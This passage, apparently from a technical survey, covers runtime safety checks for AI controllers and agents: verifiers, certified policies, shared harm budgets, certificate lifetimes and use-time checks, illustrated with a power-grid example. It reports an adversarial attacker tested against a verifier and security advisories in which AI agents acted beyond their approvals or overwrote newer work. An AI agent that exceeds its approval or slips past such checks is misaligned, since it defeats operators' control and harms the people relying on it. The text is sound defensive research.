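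Safety does not depend on the drafter, because every action the system takes has passed the verifier, whether it came from a draft or from the solver. The safety argument therefore holds even if the draft is random or malicious. It also doesn't depend on V̂, which in most of the experiments is a small neural network's estimate. Zhou and colleagues show that the safety test has to stay separate from the test that uses V̂. If a learned score were also used to decide what was safe, a small error in it could let through an action just beyond the limit.

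The guarantee on cost is looser. If V̂ is never wrong by more than ε, the extra cost compared with calling the solver at every step is at most

τ × (sum of V at the start of each accepted stretch) + (2 + τ) × ε × (number of accepted stretches)

V is the true cost of finishing with the solver. This form of the bound assumes that the solver's own repairs add no extra cost. Each stretch starts where the previous one ended, so most terms cancel when the costs are added up, and the estimate's error counts once per stretch instead of once per step. Suppose a $100 task has five accepted stretches, which begin with $100, $80, $60, $40 and $20 still to pay. A 4% tolerance on each of these amounts allows $12 extra in total, and an error of up to $1 in the estimate allows about $10 more, so the task could cost about 22% extra in the worst case.

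### The battery and power-plant experiments

Zhou and colleagues first tested the scheme on a simulated household battery, which a language model had to charge or discharge hour by hour for a day. Six models, none trained for the task, drafted four actions at a time, and each ran for 50 days. Gemma-4-12B, a model with 12 billion parameters, broke a constraint on 98% of days when the system carried out the model's drafts directly, and on no days under the scheme. Compared with having the solver make every decision, the scheme used 67% fewer solver calls and raised the cost by 3.2%.

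Four of the six models broke no constraints even when they ran directly, but they cost 35 to 42% more than the solver. The scheme cut this extra cost to between 3 and 9%. In a separate test with a simple forecast as the drafter, the safety check alone let every draft through, and the extra cost was 44.5%. Adding the learned value test cut the extra cost to 0.6% and still avoided 60% of the solver calls.

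The researchers also wrote an attacker with full knowledge of how the verifier worked, which replanned at every step to break a constraint. It succeeded in every direct run and in none under the scheme. But under this attack the solver had to make every decision, so the scheme saved no time.

The second experiment was on power-plant scheduling, which means choosing which generators to run over 48 time steps so that supply meets demand at low cost. With drafts from the eight-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, the scheme ran 2.96 times faster on average than calling the solver at every step, at 2.1% extra cost. That average is high partly because some runs sped up far more than others, and the total time for all 50 runs fell by a factor of 2.02. The worst run cost 15.5% extra. With a trivial drafter that proposed leaving the generators as they were, the scheme ran 1.79 times faster at 1.5% extra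 cost. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from skipping the solver, which took about 98% of the computing time, and less from the language model's skill.

These results assume that the verifier is correct, that the system behaves as the simulation predicts, and that the solver can find a safe action from every state the system can reach. The last assumption is demanding because a step can break no rule and still lead to a state with no safe action. For example, a grid operator might use up its last reserve power without exceeding any limit, and then have no safe response to the next fault.

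Zhou and colleagues tested the first assumption by adding random errors to the verifier's predictions in the battery task. Even errors of up to 20% of a variable's range caused no violations, although the reduction in solver calls fell from 63.5% to 44.5%. This result does not extend to a verifier that always uses the wrong limit for a line, since its errors would all be in the same direction.

The scheme also shortens the average wait but not the longest one, because the system still has to wait for the solver when a draft fails. In the scheduling test, the solver took more than ten seconds per decision on average. The grid controller has only a tenth of a second, so it could use the scheme only if the verifier checked the drafts ahead of time and a safe alternative was already prepared for each step.

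Where a quick simulation exists, a system can instead check each action before taking it. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) describes a shield that simulates one step ahead and blocks any switching action predicted to load a line above 98% of its limit. When an action is blocked, the system does nothing for that step. This check needs no vote or solver, but it cannot detect problems two steps ahead, and doing nothing during a disturbance may be dangerous.

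### Approving the decision rule itself

A certificate with the widest scope covers everything a model would do in a region of states. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) separates proofs about one step from proofs about many. A one-step proof might establish that a robot with an obstacle directly ahead never chooses "forward", even if its sensors are slightly off. But a robot can pass that test at every step and still crash, because small errors build up. A proof about many steps has to include the robot's surroundings as well as its neural network, which takes far more computation. Even the one-step problem is NP-hard, so the time an exact method needs can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

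One way round this is to find a region that the system never leaves. If every state in the region leads to a state in the region one step later, a system that starts there stays there for any number of steps. Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, look for such regions in finished controllers, such as those a manufacturer might submit to a regulator. They train a second neural network to warp the space of states until the region becomes a simple box. A verification program then tries to prove that every point in the box lands back inside it after one step.

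The method worked for all 45 controllers tested, which steered a pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart, and a simplified aircraft, each with at most six state variables. For the aircraft, the proven regions had at most 0.025% of the volume that experts had asked for, although they reached about as far as intended in several directions. The regions are probably thin and twisted, so an aircraft could have a normal reading on every instrument and still be outside them. The controller would have to check that the aircraft was inside a proven region before relying on the certificate, and the regulator would have to confirm that the region contains no unsafe state.

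Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, apply the idea to vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys. A neural network chooses a dose every 12 hours, and they prove that the drug's concentration in the blood never exceeds the toxic level, however many doses it gives. The network has to satisfy one condition:

current concentration + the peak that the new dose will add ≤ safe limit

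Each dose peaks before the next one is due, so what remains of the earlier doses can only fall. The concentration therefore stays below the limit between doses if the condition holds at every dose.

A cap on each dose would not be enough to keep the drug's concentration within the limit. Suppose the limit is 20 units, each dose adds 6, and the body clears a quarter of the drug between doses. The first dose brings the concentration to 6 units, the second to 10.5 and the third to 13.9. The seventh brings it to 20.8, which is above the limit.

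The proof covers adults aged 18 to 89 who weigh between 50 and 100 kilograms and whose temperature and white blood cell count fall within set ranges. It treats the body as a single container and assumes that patients swallow the drug, whereas hospitals normally give vancomycin for severe infections through a vein. It also fixes the rate at which the patient clears the drug, so it would no longer apply if the kidneys slowed down during treatment. The proof does not show that the treatment works, because a network that gave almost no drug would also meet the condition. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well their network treats infections.

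*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) trains networks to estimate the cheapest workable generator settings for a power grid. It then calculates the worst violation of grid limits these networks could cause across a whole range of demand, on grids with up to 793 connection points. The training method reduced the worst violations but did not eliminate them. An operator can still use a known worst case to set a safety margin. If a network might overload a 100 MW line by up to 3 MW, the operator could retrain it with a limit of 97 MW and run the verification again.

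With a certificate of this kind, the grid controller would no longer need regular votes, but the certificate would apply only to the exact network that the verifier examined. Song and colleagues, like Sirman and colleagues, verified networks with fewer than 200 neurons each, so such certificates probably suit small, specialised controllers better than language models.

### Permitted actions that add up to harm

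If a certificate for the grid allowed up to 20 MW per action, it would have the same flaw as the cap on each dose. The controller could disconnect 5 MW at each of five successive decisions, reaching 25 MW within half a second, and every action would pass the check. Over 236 decisions, the certificate would permit up to 4,720 MW. The 20 MW limit therefore has to apply to the total. Before each action, the check adds the new amount to what the controller has already disconnected and blocks the action if the sum exceeds 20 MW.

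The problem grows when several systems share a limit. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) simulates 50 AI agents that buy supplies for one company. Each may place orders of up to $50,000, and the company accepts at most $250,000 of unrecoverable loss in a day. A price alert then gives all the agents a reason to buy at once. Every purchase is within its agent's limits, yet the company exceeds its limit in all 300 runs, on average by a factor of 2.4. With 1,000 agents, the factor is 48.

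Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's remedy is a shared ledger that reserves part of the limit before an agent acts:

1. A pricing service outside the agent's control estimates how much of the purchase the company could fail to recover.
2. The ledger adds this charge to everything already spent or reserved.
3. If the sum exceeds the limit for the agent, its team or the company, the ledger refuses the purchase. Otherwise it reserves the amount.
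4. After the purchase, the ledger confirms the charge, or releases it if the agent cancelled.

The second and third steps must happen as one indivisible operation. Suppose two grid controllers share the 20 MW limit and have already disconnected 15 MW. If both read that 5 MW remain and each disconnects 4 MW, the total reaches 23 MW. If the steps are indivisible, the first controller reserves 4 MW and the second then reads that only 1 MW remains.

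With the ledger, none of the 300 runs exceeded the limit, and the average loss stayed at about half the limit at every fleet size. Stopping all purchases once losses reached the limit worked less well, because the losses had already happened by then. When reports of losses arrived late, losses grew to 2.2 times the limit. The ledger took 2.6 microseconds per reservation on one computer, with no permanent storage, so speed need not be an obstacle for the grid controller. Its main drawback was that only 14% of purchases in the sudden rush went through, and ordinary orders then had to wait until the limit was renewed.

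If the ledger charges too little for each decision, the total can exceed the limit. When Mohammadi and Bindschaedler set the charges at half their correct level, 32% of runs exceeded it. When the price alert also made purchases harder to reverse, so that the company recovered 25% of their value instead of 75%, 59% of runs exceeded it. The correct charge is easier to set for megawatts than for purchases, but the load on a circuit changes. A circuit that carried 4 MW during the vote may carry 6 MW when the controller disconnects it, so the ledger should charge the latest measurement or the highest possible load.

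The running total must also carry over when a certificate is renewed. If each new certificate started from zero, the controller could disconnect 20 MW under one and another 20 MW under the next. *Bounded Agents* (2026) closes a similar loophole in delegation. An agent that hands work to a second agent also hands over the record of what it has already used, so delegating cannot reset the limit.

Some limits can reasonably refill with time. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes a budget that refills at a steady rate and makes repeated requests use up more of it. When the budget reaches zero, the issuer revokes all the extra permissions it has granted. This suits harm that fades, as when a drug leaves the blood. It would not suit the grid, where customers stay disconnected until somebody reconnects them, so only reconnection should free up part of the 20 MW. Refilling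 also helps a patient attacker. In one of Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's tests, a limit that reset in each of three periods let through 72% of a campaign spread across them.

A running total can't detect harm that comes from a combination of different actions. An example from He and Yu is an agent that opens a firewall, widens an account's permissions, restores an older version of a service and exports its logs. Validators might reasonably approve each step, but together the steps could expose private data. To prevent this, validators have to see the whole plan, or the certificate has to rule out particular combinations. The grid certificate might forbid the controller from disconnecting both circuits that supply a hospital, even if disconnecting either one alone is acceptable and the two together carry only 6 MW.

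## How long a certificate can safely last

The grid certificate's 24 seconds come from two figures: how far the neighbouring line is from its limit, and how fast the flow on it can change. The distance to the limit is the margin. The line carried 88 MW at the last measurement and its limit is 100 MW, so the margin is 12 MW. If the flow changes by at most 0.5 MW per second, it needs at least 24 seconds to reach the limit:

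window = margin / maximum rate of change = 12 / 0.5 = 24 seconds

These seconds count from the measurement because the flow can begin to rise before the validators have finished voting.

Uncertainty about the margin shortens the window. If the meter may read 1 MW too low, the margin may be only 11 MW, so the window is 22 seconds. If the switches take half a second to open, the controller has to give the order at least half a second before the window ends. A certificate that depends on several conditions lasts only as long as the shortest of their windows. If a second line has a margin of 4 MW and the same maximum rate, the certificate lasts 8 seconds.

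This rule's guarantee holds only if the maximum rate really is a maximum. An operator might calculate this rate from the physical limits of the equipment, such as how quickly a power station can raise its output. Past records are weaker evidence because they show only the fastest change so far.

### When the change is random

The flow on a line depends on thousands of customers switching things on and off, so there may be no firm maximum rate. The operator can instead set a risk budget, η, which is the acceptable chance that the flow crosses the limit at any time during the window.

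The simplest model is driftless Brownian motion, in which the flow is as likely to rise as to fall and past changes do not affect later ones. The symbol σ stands for the typical change (the standard deviation) after one second. The typical change grows with the square root of time, so if σ is 1 MW, the typical change is 2 MW after four seconds and 4 MW after sixteen.

A symmetry argument gives the chance of crossing. Once the flow reaches the limit, it is equally likely to end the window above the limit or below it. So for every path that ends above the limit, there is an equally likely path that reached the limit and came back. The chance of crossing at some point is therefore twice the chance of ending above the limit. Setting this equal to η and solving for the time gives the first-passage rule:

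window = d² / (σ² z²)

Here d is the margin, and z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability η/2. With d = 12 and σ = 1, the window is 21.7 seconds for η = 1% (z = 2.576) and 13.3 seconds for η = 0.1% (z = 3.291).

The margin matters more here than in the first rule because the formula squares it. If the line carried 94 MW instead of 88, the margin would halve to 6 MW. The first rule's window would also halve, to 12 seconds, but the random-change window would fall by three quarters, to 5.4 seconds.

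The window can be slightly longer if the action happens at one known instant, because the flow may cross the limit earlier as long as it is back below the limit at that instant. The formula is the same except that z uses η instead of η/2, which lengthens the window for a 1% risk from 21.7 to 26.6 seconds. The grid controller needs the shorter window because it may act at any moment while its certificate is valid.

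The formula is sensitive to its assumption that the flow has no trend. If the flow also tends to rise by 0.2 MW per second, as it might in the early morning, the chance of crossing within 21.7 seconds is nearly 8% rather than 1%.

A risk of 1% per certificate also adds up quickly. If each certificate started with a 12 MW margin and lasted its full 21.7 seconds, there would be about 166 an hour, and the chance of at least one crossing in that time would be 81%. With a risk of 0.1% per certificate, it would still be 24%. A crossing does harm only if the controller disconnects customers between the crossing and the end of the window, so the risk of an accident is lower. Still, it seems better to choose an acceptable risk per year and calculate the risk per certificate from that.

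### What TRACE-RealWorld does with the deadline

*TRW* derives both versions of the random-change formula as part of TRACE-RealWorld, a system that decides when an AI planner may act on its picture of the world. The paper's example is a simulated flood rescue in which rising water can close a channel after the planner has chosen it for a boat. The channel has to stay open for the whole trip, so the system needs the stricter version of the formula, and the entire trip has to fit inside the window.

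For an action at a single instant, the operator can calculate the risk budget from the loss a mistake would cause. Suppose that sending a boat into a closed channel loses 1,000 units, while a safe detour always loses 100. If the operator accepts an expected loss of 9 units from choosing the channel wrongly, the risk budget is 9 / (1,000 − 100) = 1%. A more serious accident would lower the budget and shorten the window. For an action that takes time, the operator must separately estimate the loss from a closure partway through.

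Checking more often cannot remove the risk, because every measurement is slightly old when the system uses it. Suppose the neighbouring line carries 99 MW, which leaves a margin of 1 MW. With σ = 1, there is an 11% chance that the flow crosses the limit during the 0.4 seconds the validators need to vote. A better forecasting model would not help if the flow's movements are truly random, though additional sensors might. For a 1% risk, the formula gives a window of only 0.15 seconds at this margin, so the certificate would expire before the validators could sign it. The same is true whenever the flow is above about 98.4 MW.

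Near the limit, each new measurement may also give a shorter window than the last, so the checks can keep getting closer together indefinitely. TRACE-RealWorld therefore stops authorising an action when its deadline is less than one time step away or when the checks exceed a set rate or cost.

The formula assumes exact measurements and no trend, and neither assumption holds in real floods. In the rescue simulation, the system relied mainly on limits its designer had set and tested, such as a maximum age of 1,800 seconds for any observation behind an irreversible action. The test compared looking again every 600 seconds with an adaptive rule, under which the system looks again when new evidence could change a decision. Over 80 missions each, the adaptive rule cut the share of actions taken on outdated information from 0.215% to 0.063%. But it cost 38% more and rescued about 198 people per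 mission instead of 201, partly because it held back some trips that would have gone well. In a second simulation, a different adaptive rule reduced actions on outdated information from 1.6 to 0.6 per mission and also rescued more people. Whether a shorter window is worthwhile therefore depends on what the system loses by waiting.

### Worst cases on the road

A maximum rate is too simple when the speed itself can increase, as it can in traffic. *Patronus* (Pal, 2026) describes a simulated self-driving car in which a fast conventional planner drives while a slower, 10-billion-parameter AI model chooses among paths the planner has already checked. The model's answer applies to the scene as it was when the car's cameras captured it. To find out how long that answer can remain valid, Pal proposes calculating the earliest time each nearby vehicle or pedestrian could reach the car.

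If something approaches at speed v and accelerates at a, it covers a distance of vt + ½at² in time t. Setting this equal to the gap d and solving for t gives:

t = (−v + √(v² + 2ad)) / a

Suppose a vehicle is 40 metres away, closing at 5 metres per second, and can accelerate at 3 metres per second squared. Then v² + 2ad is 25 + 240 = 265, whose square root is about 16.3. This makes t equal to (16.3 − 5) / 3, or about 3.8 seconds. At constant speed the vehicle would take 8 seconds, so allowing for acceleration more than halves the time.

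The car does this for everything around it and takes the shortest time. It then subtracts the time the model took to answer:

validity horizon = shortest closing time − time taken to answer

If the answer took 1 second to arrive, it would remain valid for another 2.8 seconds. If no time remains, the car discards the answer. Unlike the grid certificate's window, this horizon includes only the time left when the answer arrives.

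With the present model, the certificate would often expire before the answer arrived. Pal measured a median of 10.9 seconds per answer, or about 5 seconds of simulated time, because the simulation ran at roughly half speed. In the example, the answer would arrive more than a second too late. For a five-second answer to be usable, an approaching vehicle with the same speed and acceleration would have to be at least 62.5 metres away, but the car only tracks objects within 60 metres.

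The validity horizon is planned but not yet implemented. The version Pal tested, for about 33 minutes of simulated driving, reuses the model's latest answer at every control step without checking its age, though the planner's own emergency braking offers some protection. A strict worst-case rule might reject nearly every answer in busy traffic, so it will probably need a much faster model to be practical.

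### Estimating the window from recent changes

Many systems have neither a known maximum rate of change nor a reliable model of random change. For such systems, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) estimate the validity window in *Approved Too Late* from how much the system has changed recently. They first measured how quickly approvals go out of date in five simulators of self-adjusting systems.

In each simulator, a fixed rule determines whether a proposed action is acceptable. For example, DeltaIoT, a simulated network of wireless sensors, must lose no more than 10% of its data packets. The researchers kept each proposed action unchanged and reapplied the rule to the state recorded some steps later. Their main comparison used a delay of eight steps, or a two-second wait for approval in a system that acts every quarter of a second.

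After eight steps, the verdict had changed in 5.3% of cases in the simulator that assigns computing jobs to servers and in 48.4% of cases in DeltaIoT. These figures include refusals that would have become approvals, which waste an opportunity but are not dangerous. In the simulated online marketplace, the share of changed verdicts rose from 16.5% after one step to 32.7% after eight. But in DeltaIoT it was already about 48% after one step, so a faster checker would hardly have helped there unless it could finish within the same step.

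The remedy that Shraga and colleagues propose is a simple program called the Freshness-Bounded Shield. It divides the margin by the recent volatility, a running average of how much the measured value changes per step:

window = margin / volatility

new volatility = 0.1 × size of the latest change + 0.9 × old volatility

An upper limit on the window and a minimum volatility prevent a quiet period from producing a very long window. If the delay is longer than the window, the system uses its fallback.

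In the grid example, suppose the flow has been changing by an average of 0.04 MW per 100-millisecond step. A margin of 12 MW gives a window of 300 steps, or 30 seconds. If the flow then rises by 2 MW in one step, the volatility becomes 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.236 and the margin falls to 10 MW. The new window is 42 steps, or 4.2 seconds.

The table shows how many approvals that were correct when issued had become wrong eight steps later, with and without this program.

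| Simulator | What the system adjusts | Expired approvals without the program | Expired approvals with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaIoT | Radio links between sensors | 24.0% | 0% |
| SimTune | Settings of a cloud-computing simulator | 24.7% | 0% |
| mRUBiS | Repairs to an online marketplace | 13.8% | 1.8% |
| Switch | Which object-detection model to run | 6.8% | 0% |
| SimDex | Which server handles a job | 3.4% | 0.6% |

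A program could also prevent expired approvals by rejecting almost everything, so its effect on reward matters too. The researchers measured this only in DeltaIoT, where rewards are negative and closer to zero is better. Without any check of age, the average reward was −960 and 24% of approvals expired. The full program kept the reward at −960 and cut expired approvals to zero. A version that used only the margin also had no expired approvals, but its reward fell to −1,050. A version that used only volatility had a reward of −965, but 23.9% of its approvals still expired. A fixed deadline, which rejected every approval beyond a certain age, had the worst reward, at −1,200. This is good evidence for using margin and volatility together, though it comes from one simulator and one delay.

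In this experiment the fixed rule issued the approvals, so they were all correct at first. The researchers separately tested four language models as checkers in DeltaIoT, including Claude Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Between 11.5% and 36.8% of the models' approvals were wrong eight steps later, but some of these had been wrong from the start. Nobody has yet tested the program together with a language model.

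The program estimates the validity window but can't guarantee it. If the value never changes by more than b per step, it moves by at most 8b in eight steps, so a margin of 8b is enough for that period. Because b is unknown, the program uses the average size of recent changes instead, and the next change can be much larger than that average.

The average is a cautious choice for ordinary random movement, because rises and falls partly cancel out. If the steps are independent and normally distributed, an approval that only just passes the test for eight steps has about a 1.2% chance of being beyond the limit at the eighth. But a change loses half its weight in the average after about 6.6 steps, which is two-thirds of a second for the grid controller, so a few calm seconds before a storm could produce a long window. An operator who used this method for the grid would need an average in which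 changes lose weight much more slowly, or a firm upper limit on the window.

### Using longer records

A longer record can show how far a system tends to move over a whole window. *Certified World Models as Sensing Clocks* (Wang, 2026) does this for a neural network that predicts how a machine's surroundings will change, to study how long the machine can go before it must look again.

Wang first calculated how fast small errors grow inside the network. Windows based on this growth rate alone were about ten times too long because the calculation left out the network's other errors, such as a consistent bias. Comparing the network's predictions with recorded data one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on worked better. Wang took a high percentile of the error at each distance and ended the window where it reached the tolerance, which gave windows of only two or three steps. In new data, Wang's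 upper estimates of how often the error exceeded the tolerance were 9 to 14% of windows, within the 15% limit set in advance. A simpler method that used past errors directly did equally well, so the mathematical analysis of the network added little in this test.

A grid operator could apply the simpler method to the records of the neighbouring line. For every moment in the records, a program would find the largest rise in the next 5, 10 and 20 seconds. If the rise stayed below 12 MW in 99.9% of the 10-second periods but in a smaller share of the 20-second periods, a 12 MW margin would support a 10-second window at a risk of 0.1%. The method needs no assumption about trends or randomness, but it does rely on the future resembling the records. A year of records provides little evidence about a fault that occurs once in ten years.

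### Fixed deadlines

The simplest alternative is to give every certificate the same lifetime. Anyone can check a fixed lifetime, and it needs no model of the system, but it doesn't track changes in the facts. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes this problem for the digital tokens that give AI agents access to other software. A token may still be valid after its task is complete, or it may expire partway through. A request that is acceptable as the first step of a task may also be unacceptable as the fiftieth.

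A fixed lifetime has to be short enough for the worst conditions, so it requires unnecessary checks in ordinary ones. Suppose the safe windows over 76 seconds are 24, 24, 24 and 4 seconds. A system that adapts to them needs four checks, while a fixed schedule that is always safe needs one every 4 seconds, or 19 in total. If the windows are all similar, a fixed schedule needs hardly any more checks and has the advantage of being simpler.

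Setting a certificate's lifetime for average conditions saves checks but fails when checks are most needed. In one of Wang's simulations, the upper estimate of how often a fixed schedule broke its tolerance was 13% across all intervals but 72% in eventful ones. Wang's method checked equally often on average, and its figure for eventful intervals was 16%. A window calculated from a model can also do worse than a fixed one. In the flood-rescue simulation, a looser version of Wang's idea led to outdated actions in 6.6% of cases, far more than the fixed interval did, and at about 25 times the cost.

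### Trust that fades with time

Permissions can also shrink gradually instead of ending all at once. Baxi (2026), in *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, proposes this for AI agents that spend money and sign contracts. Each agent takes tests of how reliably it follows rules, resists false information and responds to ethical pressure. Its scores determine which activities it may undertake, with higher thresholds for riskier ones. After the tests, the scores decline:

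current score = tested score × e^(−λt)

Here t is the time since the tests and λ is the rate of decline. An agent may continue with an activity until its score falls to the threshold, which gives:

window = ln(tested score / threshold) / λ

Suppose an agent's lowest score is 0.9 and λ is 0.01 per day. It may perform activities with a threshold of 0.8 for about 12 days and those with a threshold of 0.5 for about 59 days. The riskiest permissions therefore expire first. Random tests in between may detect early deterioration, and any change to the agent's weights cancels its certification.

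The formula reduces trust fastest at the start because the decline is exponential, but Baxi states that trust declines slowly at first and then faster. That pattern would need a different curve.

The larger difficulty is choosing λ. In the grid example, the maximum rate describes something an engineer can measure. It is less clear what would show that an agent's reliability falls by 1% a day, and no one has tested the proposal in practice. The score is also not a probability, so a score of 0.6 does not mean a 60% chance that the agent is still reliable. Fading trust may help decide when to retest a model after weeks or months, but it seems unsuitable for a certificate that depends on the flow in a power line.

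### Windows set by the mission

An action's deadline can also determine how old its evidence may be. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) studies an emergency vehicle that requests a green light. Before granting the request, the roadside computer needs recent evidence that nobody has tampered with its own software. A monitoring program, backed by a security chip, renews this evidence at regular intervals.

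The time available is the vehicle's distance divided by its speed. The computer must decide within that time, and the evidence must be no older than that when it decides. A vehicle 100 metres away at 25 metres per second allows 4 seconds. If the evidence was 2 seconds old when the request arrived and the decision takes 0.56 seconds, its final age is 2.56 seconds and the computer can agree. If the evidence was 3.8 seconds old, its final age would be 4.36 seconds and the computer has to refuse. The system records whether it refused because of tampering, old evidence or a late decision, whereas an ordinary yes-or-no check would not detect that the evidence was old.

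The same rule gives the shortest distance at which a request can succeed:

minimum distance = speed × (decision time + age of the evidence at the request)

At 110 kilometres per hour, the distance needed is 17 metres with brand-new evidence, 78 metres if the evidence is 2 seconds old and 323 metres if it is 10 seconds old. Nikou and colleagues used decision times measured on real hardware and simulated the vehicle in a driving simulator. They examined 60 combinations of distance, speed and age of evidence. The request could succeed in 46 of them if the evidence was renewed every 2 seconds, but in only 24 if it was renewed every 10 seconds, which the software also permits. The calculation assumes that the vehicle keeps a constant speed and the light changes immediately, so a real junction would need longer distances.

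This approach is useful for determining whether a check can finish in time, but it is a weak basis for deciding how long evidence stays true. For a vehicle 100 metres away, it allows evidence up to 7.2 seconds old at 50 kilometres per hour but only 3.3 seconds old at 110, even though slower traffic does not make the roadside computer harder to tamper with. Nikou and colleagues describe linking the age limit to the time available as a policy choice and accept that other limits are possible. The grid controller would need both kinds of limit because it has to act before the disturbance spreads and while its certificate is valid.

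### Sudden jumps

All of these rules can fail when a value changes suddenly. In the earlier example, a generator fails ten seconds into the grid certificate's window. If the failure adds 20 MW to the neighbouring line at once, the line carries at least 103 MW, even if its flow had been falling from 88 MW at 0.5 MW per second until then.

| Basis of the window | Why it fails |
|---|---|
| Margin and maximum rate | A rise of 20 MW in an instant breaks the assumed maximum of 0.5 MW per second |
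| Driftless Brownian motion | The model has no jumps, so the flow always needs time to reach the limit |
| Worst-case closing time | The calculation covers only what the car can detect, so it misses a cyclist who appears from behind a lorry |
| Recent volatility | The average rises only after the jump, when the certificate already has its window |
| Past records | The records may contain no jump of this size |
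| Fixed deadline | The lifetime stays the same whatever happens on the line |
| Fading trust | The score declines at the same pace whether or not a generator has failed |
| Mission timing | The calculation concerns the time left to act, not the state of the line |

*Convolution equivalent Lévy processes and first passage times* (2012) shows that, for one family of random processes with jumps, the most likely way to reach a distant level by a given time is a single large jump rather than gradual change. A line that has stayed far below its limit all day may therefore cross it without warning.

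Shortening the window also helps less when the flow can jump. Under the Brownian model, a flow 12 MW below its limit has practically no chance of crossing it within the first second. With jumps, the chance of crossing grows in proportion to time from the first instant. *First-passage and first-hitting times of Levy flights and Levy walks* (2019) derives this result for Lévy flights, a standard model of random movement with occasional very long leaps.

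If jumps larger than the margin occur at random, the window for a given risk is roughly:

window = risk budget / average number of such jumps per second

If jumps large enough to exceed the margin occur at a rate of one an hour, a risk budget of 0.1% allows a window of only 3.6 seconds. A larger margin lengthens the window only by making such jumps rarer.

Even a short window leaves exposure. If a jump comes at a random moment, a 24-second certificate has 12 seconds left on average, in which the grid controller makes 120 decisions. A 4-second certificate has 2 seconds left on average, enough for 20 decisions. The shorter certificate cuts the number of these decisions by five-sixths, but it needs more than six times as many votes. A single wrong decision may still be enough to overload the line.

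The operator can also reserve part of the margin for the largest jump that engineers consider possible:

window = (margin − largest jump) / maximum rate of change

If the largest jump is 8 MW, the window is (12 − 8) / 0.5 = 8 seconds. If it is 20 MW, no window is safe at 88 MW, and the line would have to carry less than 80 MW before the validators could issue any certificate. That may be too restrictive for a busy line. The alternative is to issue the certificate anyway and have the controller measure the flow again immediately before it acts.

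## What is checked at the moment of action

Just before acting, a controller runs a use-time check, a fast test to confirm that a certificate still applies. A fresh measurement is one part of this check. The grid controller's full check has seven steps, and the controller may not use the certificate for an action that fails any of them.

| Step | What the controller reads | How the step can fail | What follows |
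|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Signature | The certificate and the issuer's public key | Someone forged the certificate or altered a field | Discard the certificate and alert the operator |
| 2. Time | The end of the window and a trusted clock | The window has ended, or the clock is unreliable | Use the fallback until a new certificate arrives |
| 3. Scope | The proposed action and the permitted ones | The circuit is not on the list | Refuse this action; the listed ones remain available |
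| 4. Versions | The versions of the model and the rules now in force | Engineers changed one of them after the vote | Ask for a new vote |
| 5. Revocation | The latest revocation status | The operator withdrew the certificate, or the status is too old | Use the fallback |
| 6. Cumulative limit | The ledger of megawatts already disconnected | The action would take the total above 20 MW | Refuse, or choose a smaller action |
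| 7. Current state | The newest reading from the neighbouring line, and its age | The flow is too high, or the reading is too old | Use the fallback |

The controller checks the signature first because it has no reason to trust the other fields until the signature is verified. The measurement comes last because it starts to go out of date as soon as the sensor takes it. Since the signed text doesn't change during the window, the controller can verify the signature once, when the certificate arrives, instead of 236 times.

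*Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a working version of the broker from their earlier design. The broker checks the signature, time, scope, rule version, revocation status and current state. Each certificate covers one action, so the broker keeps no running total and instead confirms that the certificate has not been used before. The grid certificate has to serve many decisions, so it cannot be single-use, and the grid controller needs the ledger.

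The broker does not check the model's version either. This is reasonable when a certificate fixes every detail of an action, because the action is then the same whichever model proposed it. It is also reasonable for the grid if the validators established that every permitted combination is safe. The version matters when the validators relied on how the model behaves, as in the proofs about whole decision rules.

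Missing information has to count as a failure. In the profile by Wu and colleagues, an "execution grant" permits one fully specified action. Each required piece of evidence is classed as valid, unknown, missing, expired or conflicting, and only valid evidence passes. If two meters on the neighbouring line show 92 and 104 MW, the controller should treat the flow as unknown rather than pick the convenient reading.

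### Approvals that did not match the action

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines 17 published security advisories for three AI agent products, all for faults the vendors have since fixed. In 12 of them, the product did something the approval did not cover, although nothing had changed since the approval. In the other five, an approval stayed in force after something it depended on, such as a file or a policy, had changed.

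Checking later or more often that an approval is still current would have helped in only five of the 17 advisories. In the other 12, the approval was fresh but did not match what the product did. The remedy for those is to record the complete action at approval and compare it with what is about to run. For the grid, an approval to "disconnect 5 MW" would be too vague if the effect on the neighbouring line depends on which circuits the controller chooses. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern a single product, so these counts are a poor guide to how common each fault is in other products.

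An approval can also match the action exactly, and not have been revoked, but still be wrong to use. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) observed this in a coding agent in *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes*. One session asked for approval to write to a file, and while it waited, another session changed the same file. Before the first session's write, the program confirmed that the requester, file, operation and permission version were correct. It did not check whether the file was still the approved version, so it overwrote the newer work. Comparing the file's current version with the approved one before writing blocked all 160 conflicting overwrites in a controlled test.

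If an action depends on a file, any change to the file can be a reason to refuse the action. He and Yu's broker lets the operator set how much change to tolerate. With the tolerance set to zero, it refused 4.2% of requests in a simulated workload, because it treated even an edited description as a change. The grid certificate would be useless with zero tolerance, since the flow differs at every reading. Its condition has to be a limit, such as "below 100 MW", rather than a requirement that the state be the same as it was at the vote.

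All seven steps must also concern the same certificate. The grid controller often holds two at once because it renews early. Suppose the first is unrevoked but was issued under old rules, and the second was issued under the current rules but the operator has revoked it. A program that looks separately for an unrevoked certificate and for one issued under current rules would find one of each, although neither permits the action. Santos-Grueiro reproduced this mistake in constructed cases. A computer-checked proof in the same paper shows the mistake cannot occur if every item of evidence carries the identifier of its approval, provided issuers are honest and never reuse an identifier.

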